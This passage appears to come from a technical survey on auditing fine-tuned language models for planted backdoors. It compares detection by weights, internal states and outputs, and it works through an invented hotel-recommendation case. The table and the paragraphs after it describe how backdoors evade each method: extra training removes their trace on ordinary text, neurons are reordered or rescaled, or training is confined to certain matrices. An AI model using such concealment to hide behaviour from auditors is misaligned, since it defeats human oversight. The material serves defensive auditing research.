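Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, internal states and output probabilities on the same backdoors. For outputs they used Diff Mining, which lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often on ordinary text. Diff Mining is a 2026 follow-up to the Activation Difference Lens by some of the same researchers. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word for four versions of the whale backdoor. The first two methods use the J++-lens.

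| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Internal states | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained not to favor whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | over 8,000 |
| Neurons reordered and rescaled, same function | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained only in matrices that read from the residual stream | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Methods that run the model on ordinary text can detect the backdoor only if it leaves some trace there. The ordinary backdoor made whale words slightly more probable on such text, even when the model never used them. Extra training removed that trace, but the backdoor still worked.

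Reading the weights misses different things. Reordering an MLP's neurons along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, as rescaling does, but subtracting one model's weights from the other's then gives mostly noise, because unrelated weights are in the same positions. This noise would at least look suspicious, since it makes the difference large in every direction. The method missed the last version because it examined only the matrices that write to the residual stream, which training had not changed. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method. However, someone could combine these ways of hiding a backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test that.

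### From planted behaviors to ordinary post-training

Nearly all of these success rates come from models that learned one narrow thing. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data. In Bulut's, they made up 4 to 22 percent, and the detection rate fell from 15 of 16 models at the highest share to 11 of 16 at the lowest. A real attacker could hide far fewer examples in a much larger dataset. The strongest directions might then reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might appear only in much weaker ones.

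Minder and colleagues tested how much their result depends on narrow training. They found little or no readable trace when they compared models before and after general chat training. The trace also became much weaker when they mixed ordinary text into the data for planted false facts. With equal amounts of ordinary and false-fact text, no agent's average score was above 2 out of 5. The models trained on mixed data still learned the false facts to some degree, though one of the three learned them noticeably less well after even a small amount of ordinary text was added. They conclude that the trace is probably a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss a little by always being slightly more likely to write about cake.

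The order of training may also matter. The same agent did about as well when the researchers compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, a difference that also includes all of the chat training. Narrow training at the end can therefore stand out against a much broader change. The results with mixed data make it doubtful that a narrow behavior would stand out as well if developers mixed it into the broad training.

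The best evidence about ordinary post-training comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who applied their method to released chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected the conversations with the highest and lowest values along each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarize what those conversations had in common. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

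The method therefore pointed to a real habit that they could confirm by testing, but the number of directions was a poor measure of the habit's strength. OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama but used emoji four times as often. Comparing the directions with OLMo's public training data also gave mixed results. Political content made up about 2 to 4 percent of the sampled data, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic may not always change behavior. Either way, a missing direction is weak evidence that a model learned nothing about a topic.

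An auditor also can't rule out unwanted behavior just because a model's weight changes are few or small. In *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) showed that a sparse edit can do its intended job and also carry an unwanted behavior.

### Testing which changes cause a behavior

Once an auditor has found a behavior and can produce it on demand, the tools from earlier sections can help explain it. A sensible order is to measure the changes, revert sets of them, graft the promising sets, compare the results with random sets, and test combinations, checking at every stage that the model still works. An invented case shows what each step adds.

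Suppose a fine-tuned model recommends one hotel chain in 85 percent of its answers to travel questions, while its base model does so in 5 percent. The gap $G$ is 80 percentage points. The auditor divides the layers into three equal groups and finds that the late layers hold 60 percent of the squared change in the weights, the middle layers 15 percent and the early layers 25 percent. This shows only where the weights changed. Before going on, the auditor should check that both models use the same number format, since rounding can hide small changes.

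Reverting the late layers leaves the recommendation rate at 80 percent, and reverting the middle layers leaves it at 30 percent. As fractions of the gap, these are

$$\text{revert(late)} = \frac{85-80}{80} = 6.25\%, \qquad \text{revert(middle)} = \frac{85-30}{80} = 68.75\%.$$

The late changes are the largest, but removing them barely affects this behavior as long as the other changes stay in place. They may still matter for something else the model learned. The middle changes are necessary for more than two thirds of the behavior. Their effect is about 4.6 times their share of the squared change, while the effect of the late changes is about a tenth of their share.

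The auditor then copies only the middle layers into the base model, and the rate rises to 40 percent:

$$\text{graft(middle)} = \frac{40-5}{80} = 43.75\%.$$

The middle changes alone therefore produce less than half of the behavior. An auditor who had stopped after the reverts might have wrongly reported that the behavior lies in the middle layers.

Each of these hybrids also gives evidence about the other layers, because reverting the late layers produces the same model as grafting in both the early and middle layers.

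| Layers with fine-tuned weights | Recommendation rate | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| Middle | 40% | 43.75% |
| Early and late | 30% | 31.25% |
| Early and middle | 80% | 93.75% |
| All | 85% | 100% |

Adding the early changes to the middle ones raises the rate from 40 to 80 percent, so the early changes matter a great deal, although nobody has yet tested them separately. The middle changes alone account for 43.75 percent of the gap, and all the other changes alone account for 31.25 percent. The remaining 25 percent appears only when both sets are present.

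Three combinations are missing from the table, and the most useful is the one with fine-tuned middle and late layers. If its rate is near 40 percent, the early changes are necessary and the late ones can't replace them. If its rate is about 80 percent, the middle changes need either the early or the late changes, but not both, and reverting only one of those two groups wouldn't reveal this. Three groups make only eight combinations, so the auditor can test them all.

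For comparison, the auditor should also revert several random sets of weights of each of two sizes. If the three groups have equal numbers of weights, a random third of the model's weights matches the middle layers in number but holds about a third of the squared change instead of 15 percent. A random 15 percent of the weights matches the middle layers in squared change but contains fewer weights. If the rate stays close to 85 percent after the auditor reverts these random sets, the middle layers matter more than either their number of weights or the size of their changes would suggest.

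Reverting scattered weights is an imperfect comparison because it weakens the change slightly in every layer instead of removing it from a few, so comparing other blocks of layers is also useful. The late layers already provide such a comparison in this example. Reverting them removes four times as much squared change as reverting the middle layers but lowers the rate by only 5 points.

Even that 5-point drop may be noise. With 200 travel questions per model, the difference between 85 and 80 percent is about 1.3 standard errors, if we treat the two runs as independent. With 2,000 questions per model, it would be about 4 standard errors. A drop from 85 to 30 percent would be clear with either number of questions.

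Finally, a hybrid could have a low recommendation rate because it is broken and writes nonsense. The auditor should give each hybrid some general tests and check that it still answers travel questions sensibly, much as Zheng and colleagues did with their coding hybrids. If the hybrid with reverted middle layers gives good travel advice without recommending the hotel chain, the explanation is much stronger.

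Even then, the tests explain only the difference between the two models. An auditor needs activation patching or a similar method to find the older weights that the behavior also relies on.

### Without the base model or the trigger

An auditor without the base model can't compute a weight difference, so can't measure, revert or graft anything. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their monitor to the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights instead. It detected every triggered prompt for some models and was close to chance for others. Bulut describes another 2026 study, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 examined single models whose weights they could inspect and run. Of 114 models with a planted backdoor, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent. But GPT-6 Astra never concluded that a model was clean. It flagged one of 103 unmodified public models and gave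 no verdict on the other 102.

An auditor without the original base model can still use prompts that trigger the behavior to find which components of the fine-tuned model produce it. But the auditor can't tell whether fine-tuning created those components, altered them slightly or left them alone. Using a different model as the base doesn't solve this, because the weight difference then includes every other change between the two models.

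An auditor who lacks the trigger can compare the two models only on prompts without it. If the backdoor is well hidden, the models behave alike on those prompts, so the gap $G$ is zero and the fractions for reverting and grafting, which divide by $G$, are undefined. The auditor can make any hybrid but can't tell whether it still contains the backdoor.

An auditor may be able to use the weights to choose which triggers to test. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it activates the directions that changed most. For three of the five backdoors, a word from the trigger came first or second. For the other two, words related to the behavior, such as "hate" and "whale", came first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. In the three successful cases, the trigger words also ranked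 high in the control models, which had seen the same words in training but had no backdoor. The list therefore supplies only candidates, and the auditor has to add each one to ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behavior changes. If one works, the auditor can then run the tests for causes.

If none works, the auditor can't conclude that the model has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that an undetectable backdoor is possible in principle. Reverting every weight would remove anything planted during fine-tuning, but also the abilities the company fine-tuned the model to gain.
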